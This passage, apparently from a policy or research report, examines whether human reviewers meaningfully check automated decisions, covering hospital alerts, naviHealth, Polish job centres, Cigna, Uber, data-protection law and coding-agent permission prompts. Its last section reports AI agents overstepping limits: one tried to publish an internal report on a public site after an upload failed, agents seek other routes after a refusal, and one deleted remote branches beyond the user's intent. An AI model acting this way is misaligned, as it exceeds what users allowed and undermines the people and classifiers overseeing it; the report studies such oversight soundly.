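Hospitals have good reasons to want these tools. Software can watch every patient's records all day, which no nurse can do. Epic, which makes a widely used sepsis model, says studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with it, although outside evaluations found it much less accurate than Epic's marketing suggested. Epic has since released a second version. Nogueira and Gleason, in *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, criticise many hospital systems but praise CONCERN, an early-warning system that researchers at Columbia University built by studying how nurses work. They report that CONCERN reduced deaths and shortened hospital stays.

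Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half the alerts from its central monitoring team are false alarms. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to check each one. If the other half concern patients who really are getting worse, checking two patients to find one in danger is a good use of a nurse's time. But Mitchell complains that the checks pull nurses away from other patients whom staff already know to be at high risk, and the alert system does not account for this. Kaiser says that it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to its care teams.

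Too many false alarms can also make nurses miss real ones. Nogueira and Gleason describe a home-care nurse, Maria, who hurried to a patient with heart failure after an alert about his weight and blood pressure. She found him laughing with his grandson after a weekend of homemade dumplings. Maria was free to judge each alert for herself, but after three false alarms in a month, she admitted that she had begun to delay her responses.

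The override rate shows very little here. If half the alerts are false, an ideal nurse would dismiss half of them, but so would a nurse who tossed a coin. For both nurses, the override rate would set an upper limit of 100% on the catch rate. It also leaves out patients who deteriorated without an alert. To judge the nurses' decisions and find the cases the algorithm missed, a hospital would need to follow up the patients whose alerts nurses dismissed and those who became seriously ill without one.

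Nogueira and Gleason also cite a survey of 2,300 nurses by the largest American nurses' union. Among those who worked where AI heavily directed care, 69% said that the algorithm routinely contradicted what they knew to be right, and most could not override it. The union has an interest in the result, and a nurse who disagrees with an algorithm isn't always right. But nurses can't act as a check on a system they can't override, even if their judgement is good.

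Nurses can sometimes influence a tool before it reaches the ward. At UC Davis Health, Melissa Beebe used her union's contract to demand a formal discussion before managers introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs. She felt that managers saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. She objected, among other things, that the sensor was supposed to help detect strokes but measured signs that appear only late in a stroke. The hospital tried it anyway and dropped it after about a year, saying it offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. That decision seems to have rested on the pilot rather than on the discussion she had secured.

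### naviHealth's 1% target

Case managers at naviHealth had to meet a numerical target as well as satisfy their supervisors. The company manages rehabilitation for patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people. It belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer. Ross and Herman (2023) investigated naviHealth for the health news outlet STAT, using internal documents and interviews with current and former employees.

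The nH Predict algorithm compared each patient with six million earlier patients in a database and predicted how long the patient would need to stay in a nursing home. Case managers, many of them nurses or therapists, ran the algorithm, gathered the medical records and recommended either more care or an end to payment. One of naviHealth's doctors then made the final decision. The case managers had expertise and spoke to the patients, but they could not extend a stay that the doctor wanted to end.

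In 2022, naviHealth told case managers to keep their patients' total days within 3% of the algorithm's predictions, and in 2023 it tightened the target to less than 1%. If the algorithm predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, their actual stays had to add up to fewer than 101. Former employees said that anyone who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

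Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her in 2023 for missing her performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed deadlines for filing documents, which she blamed on her caseload, so it is unclear whether the company would have fired her for missing the length-of-stay target alone.

UnitedHealth said it was "false" that naviHealth gives employees incentives to use a tool to deny care, and that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson said the 1% figure was one of several measures, that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it, and that they did not apply it to individual patients. The documents show that the target existed, but the evidence of how strictly supervisors enforced it comes mostly from former employees, some of whom left unhappily. Several of them thought the algorithm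 was useful, and one supported the aim of getting patients home sooner, where their risk of infection is lower.

Even a target that covers a whole caseload puts pressure on decisions about individual patients. One case manager had 27 patients. If the algorithm allotted each of them 17 days, the 1% target left fewer than five spare days in total. LeadingAge, an association that represents nursing homes, told a Senate inquiry about a patient whose predicted stay was 13.2 days but who was prescribed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. Extending that one stay would have used up the spare days for about 94 patients allotted 17 days each, unless others left early.

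### A penalty for being right

The stopping threshold, F / (F + M), assumes that a reviewer pays only for stops that turn out to be mistaken. But naviHealth's target counted every extra day, including days that a patient clearly needed. Call the personal cost of any extension, right or wrong, T. If p is the probability that the algorithm's date is too early, winning an extension costs the case manager T + (1 − p)F on average, and accepting the date costs her pM. She is better off pressing for more care only if

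p > (F + T) / (F + M)

Suppose that F is 1 and M is 9, so that her conscience and the risk of blame weigh heavily on her. The threshold then rises quickly as T grows:

| Cost to her of any extension (T) | She presses for more care if the chance that the patient needs it is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 90% |
| 9 or more | No chance is high enough |

Once T is as large as M, she is better off staying silent even when she is certain that the date is wrong, so more expertise can't help. The numbers are invented, but former case managers described a similar choice between their job performance and their conscience. An employer could reduce T by auditing a sample of extensions and counting only the unnecessary ones against staff.

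Criticism over patients' appeals gave Lynch little reason to recommend longer stays, because her supervisor treated an appeal as a failure to persuade the patient. Lynch recalled the supervisor telling her that her appeals were too high and asking whether she had found out why patients were appealing. She took this to mean that she should have explained the algorithm to them better. Appeals might have raised M if a successful one against a premature cut-off had led to questions about the judgement of the case manager who recommended it.

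Case managers who did object often failed to change the decision. In 2021, several complained that doctors had cut off payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, even though it was clear from the notes that the patients weren't ready to leave. A supervisor replied that one of the doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A senior manager later told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its doctors to read every document in a case. Lynch and the other case managers interviewed for the later articles said that most of their requests for extensions failed.

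### What the length-of-stay figures leave out

The 1% figure is a little like an override rate, because it measures how far patients' stays departed from the algorithm's predictions. But it is a net figure, so long and short stays cancel out. In 2023, it included patients who left early because they had gone back to hospital. If a case manager with 100 allotted days extended one stay by nine days, and another ended eight days early because the patient was readmitted, the total would be 101 days. This would look like near-perfect agreement, even though the algorithm had been badly wrong about two patients.

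Close agreement also doesn't prove that the predictions were accurate. If the algorithm predicts 17 days and the insurer stops paying on day 17, many patients will leave that day because they can't afford to stay, and the company will record a correct prediction. Vinas and colleagues found that an AI's meaningless labels misled the physicians they studied in much the same way.

According to Ross and Herman, federal records show that insurers or independent reviewers eventually overturn most denials of skilled nursing care that patients appeal. This suggests many wrong decisions got past the insurers' own staff, but it doesn't give the error rate, because only a fraction of patients appeal and they may be the ones with the strongest cases. Patients who won could also be denied again soon afterwards. One former case manager said her supervisor told her to request new records at once for patients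 who had won, so that the company could start another review. The company said it sometimes issued a second denial because an obstacle to discharge no longer existed, and sometimes because it disagreed with the outside reviewer.

Management could also change how much authority staff had very quickly. Until November 2023, frontline staff handling rehabilitation requests could not approve them for most permanent nursing-home residents. They had to send those cases to doctors, who usually refused, according to one current and one former employee. Then managers told staff to use more discretion. The company said an internal review prompted the change, which came shortly before federal audits were due to begin.

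Patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of their claims but let them proceed with two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The judge did not decide whether the denials were wrong.

### Polish clerks who rarely changed the category

Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, called profiles, which determined what help they could get. It scored the answers to 24 questions, eight of which were already on file and 16 of which a clerk entered during an interview. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, while those in profile III could get hardly any. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports that 65% of unemployed people were in profile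 II, 33% in profile III and 2% in profile I.

The government meant the system to be advisory, and clerks had the final say over each person's profile. They changed fewer than 4% of the profiles it computed. Yet 44% of job-centre staff said the system was useless in their everyday work, according to an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019).

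Clerks had to give a reason for changing the computed profile but not for accepting it. Even a short written reason takes time and leaves a record that a manager can question later. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who were critical of the algorithm still rarely corrected it. They point to ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, the role of managers, working conditions, and differences in how individual clerks saw their responsibility. These explanations differ from automation bias because they can apply even when a clerk thinks the profile is wrong.

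The official override rate probably understates how often clerks got the profile they wanted. A clerk who disagreed with a likely result could choose different answers during the interview so that the software computed the profile she preferred. She would not have to justify the change, and the files would show her agreeing with the computer. GISWatch reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person's expectations, while others treated the computer as the ultimate decision-maker. A low override rate could therefore come from clerks who changed many profiles this way as well as clerks who never questioned one, and it can't show whether the unrecorded changes were right.

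The upper limit on the catch rate is hard to calculate because nobody had measured how often the algorithm was wrong. Officials had adjusted its formula to produce set proportions, at first 20% of people in profile I, 60% in II and 20% in III. In 2015, they changed the proportions to 15, 70 and 15, which they expected to affect the classification of more than 10% of unemployed people. If the new version had been right for everyone whose classification changed, the old one would have been wrong for over 10% of unemployed people, and official corrections of fewer than 4% could have fixed at most two in five of its errors. But there is little reason to think either version was right, since officials had not tested whether the profiles matched what people needed.

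An override rate is much more informative when someone knows which recommendations were wrong. At a child-welfare hotline in the United States, a tool accidentally gave staff some miscalculated risk scores, and in many of those cases the staff appropriately overrode it. The accident tested staff much as deliberately planted errors would have, and it showed that workers can notice a machine's mistakes on the job.

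The Polish scheme ended because of a legal challenge. In 2018 the constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny, ruled it unconstitutional because the rules on which personal data it could use belonged in an act of parliament, not in a minister's regulation. The government stopped using it in 2019. The court also criticised the lack of a legal framework for unemployed people to ask for a different profile. They often knew most about their own circumstances, but had no clear procedure for telling the clerk that their profile was wrong.

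### Doctors who spent seconds on a claim

The doctors who reviewed claims for the American insurer Cigna had medical training, the authority to approve or refuse payment, and much more status than a Polish clerk or a naviHealth case manager. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a Cigna system picked out claims where the treatment didn't match the company's list of accepted treatments for the diagnosis. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they reportedly refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

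Cigna disputed the reporting, saying that the system speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody loses care. A patient may still have to pay the bill, however. If comparing a treatment with a list takes no medical judgement, as Cigna could also argue, then a doctor's signature adds nothing to the computer's comparison.

The stopping threshold hardly applies to these doctors, because a doctor who hasn't opened a patient's file has no evidence about that patient to base a suspicion on. Expertise, authority and standing are of little use to a reviewer who doesn't look at the case, and making it easier for these doctors to object would have changed almost nothing.

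The time Cigna's doctors spent on each claim is better evidence of whether they reviewed it properly than how often they overrode the system, because nobody can read a medical file in a second. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim and reversed one refusal in ten would mostly be guessing. At the same speed, the housing charity's clerk would get through all 214 pairs of supplier records in just over four minutes. Taking longer would not prove that she had read them, since she could leave the screen open while doing something else.

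## Uber's account reviewers and the legal test of human involvement

Four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud took the company to court in Amsterdam. Uber replied that its staff in Kraków, Poland, had reviewed each case. The judges had to decide whether those reviews counted as meaningful human involvement, and they depended on Uber for the evidence. Journalists could question Cigna's reviews because they had figures for how long each one took, but the drivers had no such figures for Uber's.

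### Two employees in Kraków

*Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes Uber's procedure. Software called ERAF searched for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Their instructions were to examine other facts and circumstances as well as the software's findings. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, Uber could close an account only if both agreed.

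The two employees were a gate, and in principle a strong one, because either could keep the account open. If each had independently noticed half of the software's mistakes and always objected, together they would have stopped 75% of them. But the pairs in Skitka's experiment did no better than individuals, and each Uber employee may likewise have relied on the other to look carefully. The employees also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because Uber told the drivers that its decision was final. An employee who helped close an honest driver's account might never have found out, which would have made M, the reviewer's personal loss from a missed error, very low.

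In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's explanation and ruled that there had been meaningful human intervention. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about three of the four drivers. It held that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court as saying that Uber had not made clear the employees' "qualifications and level of knowledge". After a temporary block, the risk team was supposed to be able to talk to the driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court had no examples or figures showing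 that the team ever did so.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which the judges thought made real human involvement plausible enough. An interview can improve a check, because a driver may have an innocent explanation for a pattern of trips that the software treats as fraud. But an interviewer can also listen politely and then do what the software recommends, which Pandolfo and colleagues would call token listening.

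The court found that Uber had failed to prove that the Kraków employees did more than approve everything. It did not find that they actually approved everything or that they were incompetent. If they had often cleared innocent drivers, Uber could have helped its case by reporting how often, but an override rate alone would not have shown how many wrongly accused drivers they missed.

Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", including meaningful human review. It added that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020.

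### What Article 22 restricts

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies may make such decisions only in a few circumstances, such as when the person explicitly consents.

Companies could easily evade the rule if any human click counted as involvement. The Dutch legal scholar Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities therefore rule out symbolic involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines' test does not cover the reviewer's status, and the appeal court's reported reasons did not address what would have happened to a Kraków employee who kept clearing drivers the software had flagged.

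Courts can also examine the steps before a person formally decides. Baum and Laux cite the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A lender that relies heavily on the score can't avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee sign the refusal.

A company that convinces a court that its reviewers matter can also avoid explaining its algorithm. The Dutch appeal court held that people are entitled to an explanation of an algorithm's logic only when the decision was solely automated, so the fourth driver's request failed. Under this reading, reviewers who never catch an error can still spare a company from giving an explanation, if a court believes they matter. Metikoš thinks the reading is too narrow, because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Austria's data protection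 authority took a broader view in 2020, when it granted a request for an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated.

*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that after Uber lost, it sent more information about its human review and again argued that its decisions were not automated. In October 2023, the District Court ruled that Uber owed €584,000 for failing to explain its decisions to two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day.

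In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million in a separate case that began with complaints from French drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, the fine covered temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and temporary or permanent deactivation for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human had intervened in these decisions, so, unlike the appeal court, it didn't have to judge the quality of a review. Uber has appealed, and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

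### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act is more specific about what an overseer must be able to do. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises the two main provisions. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

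Neither duty applies yet. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses in areas such as employment, credit, education and the administration of justice. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a few days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

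Baum and Laux argue that Article 22 and Article 14 call for different kinds of involvement. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, whereas Article 14 requires someone who stands outside the normal process and can correct it. One person can do both jobs. A Kraków employee might have judged each driver's file well without noticing that the software kept accusing a group of innocent drivers. Under Article 14, she would also need to be able to recognise a fault like that and stop the software. Few of the physicians in the study Neely describes managed to recognise such a fault.

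The Act leaves out many of the decisions that AI agents make. Tidying supplier records isn't on its list of high-risk uses, so the housing charity would have no duty under Article 26 to train its clerk or give her any authority. Article 22 wouldn't help much either, because it protects individuals, and the roofer and scaffolder are firms.

### Britain and California

On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced the general ban on significant automated decisions in its version of Article 22 with a more permissive system based on safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organisations must tell people about such decisions, let them comment on and contest the decisions, and provide human intervention on request.

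A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament used those words in both the general rules and the amended law-enforcement provisions of the Data Protection Act, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). The Information Commissioner's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), is meant to help organisations work out which of their decisions fall under the new rules. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* advises employers that a reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome and must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. A reviewer who can object only after a rejection letter has gone out does not meet the second requirement.

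A British company now has less reason to pretend that a person reviews its decisions, since it can often lawfully make them without one. But it still has some reason to exaggerate what its reviewers do, because the safeguards for automated decisions don't apply when a person is meaningfully involved.

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making, adopted in 2025, define human involvement more closely. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The analysis requirement is useful because it covers what reviewers do as well as what they are able to do. Cigna's doctors could not have met it at the speed journalists reported. Businesses that already use automated systems for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027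 to comply with the regulations.

### Protection for the reviewer who objects

These rules address authority and expertise much more than standing. The exception is the EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as Uber that organise work through an app. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. It also protects the people who oversee automated decisions from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job.

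| Rule | Authority | Expertise | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with its guidelines | Able to change the decision | Competent to change it | No specific protection |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Able to override and stop the system | Competence and training | "Support", with no detail |
| UK statute | Only "meaningful" involvement | Only "meaningful" involvement | No specific protection |
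| California regulations | Able to make or change the decision | Able to interpret and use the output | No specific protection |
| Platform Work Directive | Able to override automated decisions | Competence and training | Protection from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment |

Read generously, "support" in the AI Act might include backing a reviewer whose objection annoys a manager, but an employer could just as easily take it to mean providing a help desk. EU whistleblower law protects employees who report breaches of the Act, but it may not cover a reviewer who rejects an algorithm's recommendation, because she usually isn't reporting a breach.

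The Platform Work Directive is too new for anyone to know how well its protection works. Member states had until December 2026 to put it into national law, a deadline that *The EU Platform Work Directive* (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026) gives when discussing the directive's rules on employment status. The protection would lower F, the harm a false stop does to the reviewer, if reviewers believed in it. But an employer may be able to discourage overrides without punishing anyone for a particular one. A reviewer disciplined for missing a caseload target like naviHealth's would have to prove that her overrides were the real reason.

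### What a regulator can verify

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that Article 14 sets a standard regulators can't easily check. They can see that a company assigned and trained someone to oversee a system, but not whether that person would override a wrong answer. Bauer cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians used AI to help diagnose knee-ligament tears from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made while using the AI, although their qualifications would probably have convinced a regulator that they were well suited to the task.

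An inspector can verify a reviewer's authority and time more easily than their expertise. Testing authority takes a few minutes: the inspector asks a reviewer to reject a case, sees what happens, and then searches the records for rejected cases that a supervisor reopened. The inspector can also use logs of the time spent on each case to identify reviewers who can't have read the files. Training certificates are weaker evidence of expertise, since planted errors misled even the doctors in Pakistan who had AI training.

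A regulator could learn more about the reviewers' expertise and attention from seeded errors. An inspector could have put the files of 50 drivers known to be honest into the Kraków team's queue, each with a false fraud signal, and counted how many the team cleared. Uber would have had to keep the test cases from affecting real accounts. As Langer and colleagues point out, such tests are expensive to run in every workplace, so a regulator might reserve them for decisions that deprive people of their income or liberty.

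Standing is the hardest to verify. An inspector could check whether the reviewers who most often overruled the system lost shifts or contracts. But a team of ten would be too small to show a pattern, and managers can usually give another reason for letting someone go. If one reviewer's dismissal frightens the others into approving everything, the records will show no further retaliation because there will be no more overrides to punish. Confidential interviews might reveal more, though Hofling's questionnaire suggests that people may be bad at predicting their own courage.

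### Legal duties and paperwork

The best argument for legal duties is that outsiders can't otherwise find out what a reviewer does. The Uber drivers had no access to the Kraków office, but Article 22 let them challenge the company, and the appeal court ruled against Uber on points where the company failed to support its account. Legal duties also give employers a reason to care about the quality of a check whose failures mostly hurt other people. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the violations that led to the fine. Enforcement can evidently change what a company does, but a company that adds reviewers to satisfy a regulator may add ones who check badly.

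Critics object that such duties reward paperwork. After the 2023 judgment, a company that wanted to protect itself could file its reviewers' qualifications, hold a five-minute interview with each driver and list the cases in which staff disagreed with the software, all without catching many more errors. Regulators already struggle to get consistent results, and the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

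This objection is strongest against duties that an employer can meet by appointing a reviewer and recording her training. It is weaker against a duty to give her a working reject button, because an inspector can test the button. Some paperwork is also useful, since an interview gives the driver a chance to correct the software, and a list of disagreements gives a court something to examine.

Some paperwork requirements weaken human review. Polish job centres required clerks to give a reason when they changed the profile a computer had assigned to a jobseeker, but not when they accepted it, which made accepting it easier. A regulator that demanded written reasons only for overrides would put the same pressure on reviewers. It could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including approvals.

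## Developers asked to approve a coding agent's commands

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. The developer who approves those commands is better placed to check an AI than Poland's job-centre clerks or naviHealth's case managers. She can stop a command from running by rejecting it, and she rarely has to persuade anyone or justify her decision. She may also know the project better than anyone else. If she approves a command that destroys her own files, it probably isn't because she fears a superior.

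Not every developer has all these advantages. A junior may be working in unfamiliar code, and a deadline makes every interruption more costly.

### What the developer sees

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode that pauses before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. The developer sees the proposed action and can approve it, refuse it or tell the program to stop asking about similar commands. In the newer auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier reviews the actions instead. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026.

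Most prompts to run a command show one line of code, which gives the reviewer very little information. Prompts to edit a file often include a preview of the changed lines, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out, but the more common prompts for commands don't show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The request looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code setup.py contains, so a developer who reads the whole prompt could still approve the deletion of her work.

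The same researchers found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of those 105, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt lacked the information they needed to decide. Some reports involved both problems.

Rejecting a command doesn't always stop the agent either. Agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. They may do the same when a command fails. At Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt. A person reviewing the commands would have had to notice that the second one would send the report to a public site.

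### Approving by habit

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The company attributes much of this high approval rate to approval fatigue, since manual review can mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

Users reject 3% of prompts, but this override rate doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they catch. As Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

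Users' settings are better evidence that many have stopped reading permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python script or something similarly broad, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a study of 16 people in which three said they read prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

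Skipping the prompts can be reasonable. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer needs 20 seconds to read each prompt properly. She would spend more than five hours reading for every dangerous command. Restoring a deleted folder from a backup would probably take less time than that, though dealing with a leak of her customers' data would not.

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve its commands by habit. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference was not statistically significant. Code review can't make up for a careless approval, because a command that reads a password or deletes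 a database may leave no trace in the finished code.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and get tired of answering more prompts. Developers working on safety-critical systems, where a missed error could injure someone, also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action.

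Inspecting diffs, which show exactly which lines have changed, did go with closer review. Developers who inspected them were less likely to approve four types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and reading secret files. Perhaps people learn what to look for by reading diffs, or perhaps cautious people read both diffs and prompts. All these answers are self-reports from volunteers, so the survey is better evidence of how habits are related than of how common each one is.

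### Plans and commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for individual commands. Claude Code's users evidently don't approve everything they are asked to review.

A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the work in ordinary language and arrives before the agent has changed anything, while the developer is still thinking about what she wants. It also takes less time to review. If a plan leads to 100 commands, she might spend five minutes reading the plan, compared with about 33 minutes if she reads each command for 20 seconds. This suggests that companies might get more from a reviewer by asking fewer, larger questions.

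But the two rejection rates measure different things. A user rejects a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and telling Claude what to change, so many rejections may be requests for a different design, unrelated to danger. Plans may also be flawed far more often than commands. If half of all plans needed changes and 1% of commands were dangerous, users could reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands while catching a larger share of the dangerous commands than of the flawed plans.

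A plan also can't show a mistake that the agent makes later. Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project) and deleted branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A plan to remove old branches would probably have looked fine. The first option for approving a plan normally switches the session to auto mode, so the developer may never see the commands that follow.

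In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested two ways of asking people fewer questions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance, went beyond what the user had requested.

| How people gave permission | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
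|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Decided only on actions that an AI model passed to them | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make participants stricter, even though all seven unrequested actions were among the ten. Each rule was broader than a prompt because it covered a whole category, such as spending money. But participants mostly avoided deciding in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Some participants in this group joined later and were not randomly assigned, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised trial.

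One click by the accounts clerk would already merge 214 pairs of records. Combining forty such requests into one would save her clicks but wouldn't show her the roofer's bank details. A broader request is useful if it puts the decision in terms the reviewer understands and includes the facts she needs. Yan's prompts did this by naming the data, recipient or amount involved, which may help explain why people who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones.

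### A dangerous command shown to 1,053 testers

Anthropic commissioned a study of whether people notice a dangerous command among ordinary ones. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Each tester saw only one of these seeded errors, so the study measured the group's catch rate rather than any individual's.

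The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
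| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is only about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone (89.0%), but 76 points more than the tester alone.

The person adds so little partly because the testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They blocked 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If they had been equally likely to block both kinds, they would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six. A second reviewer is most valuable when she notices what the first one misses, as a nurse may notice a dialysis catheter that an algorithm ignores. The testers had no private knowledge of the project to draw on in this way.

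The overlap doesn't directly show how well people would do as a second check, because the testers weren't reviewing commands that a classifier had already passed. If they had been, they might have relaxed even more, as people did with the automated aids in Skitka's experiments. But they might have done better if the classifier had sent them only a few doubtful cases. Auto mode does something like this when it returns to manual prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, but the trial didn't test this.

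The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not fall. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, but those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start. Randomly placing the dangerous command among a fixed number of prompts would rule out this second explanation.

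However, fatigue within a session can't be the main reason for the low catch rate. Even if every tester had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would still have missed about five in six dangerous commands. Shorter sessions or regular breaks might help, but not nearly enough. The testers may have picked up the habit of approving commands in earlier work, failed to understand these commands, or not cared what happened in a test environment.

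The trial's published results don't include how many safe commands either side rejected. Anthropic's earlier tests suggest that the classifier rejects few, since a previous version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. That version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The trial's clearly dangerous commands would not have tested this weakness much. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits on what the agent could touch were not. Yan reports that automated permission systems missed some of the oversteps in their benchmark, so 89%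 isn't a fixed property of the classifier.

### Status, stake and fatigue

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and customers who don't have to approve each command can leave the agent running for hours. It published the trial in an announcement that made the classifier the default. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be due to chance, but the company chose the environment, the dangerous commands and the kind of person to compare with its classifier.

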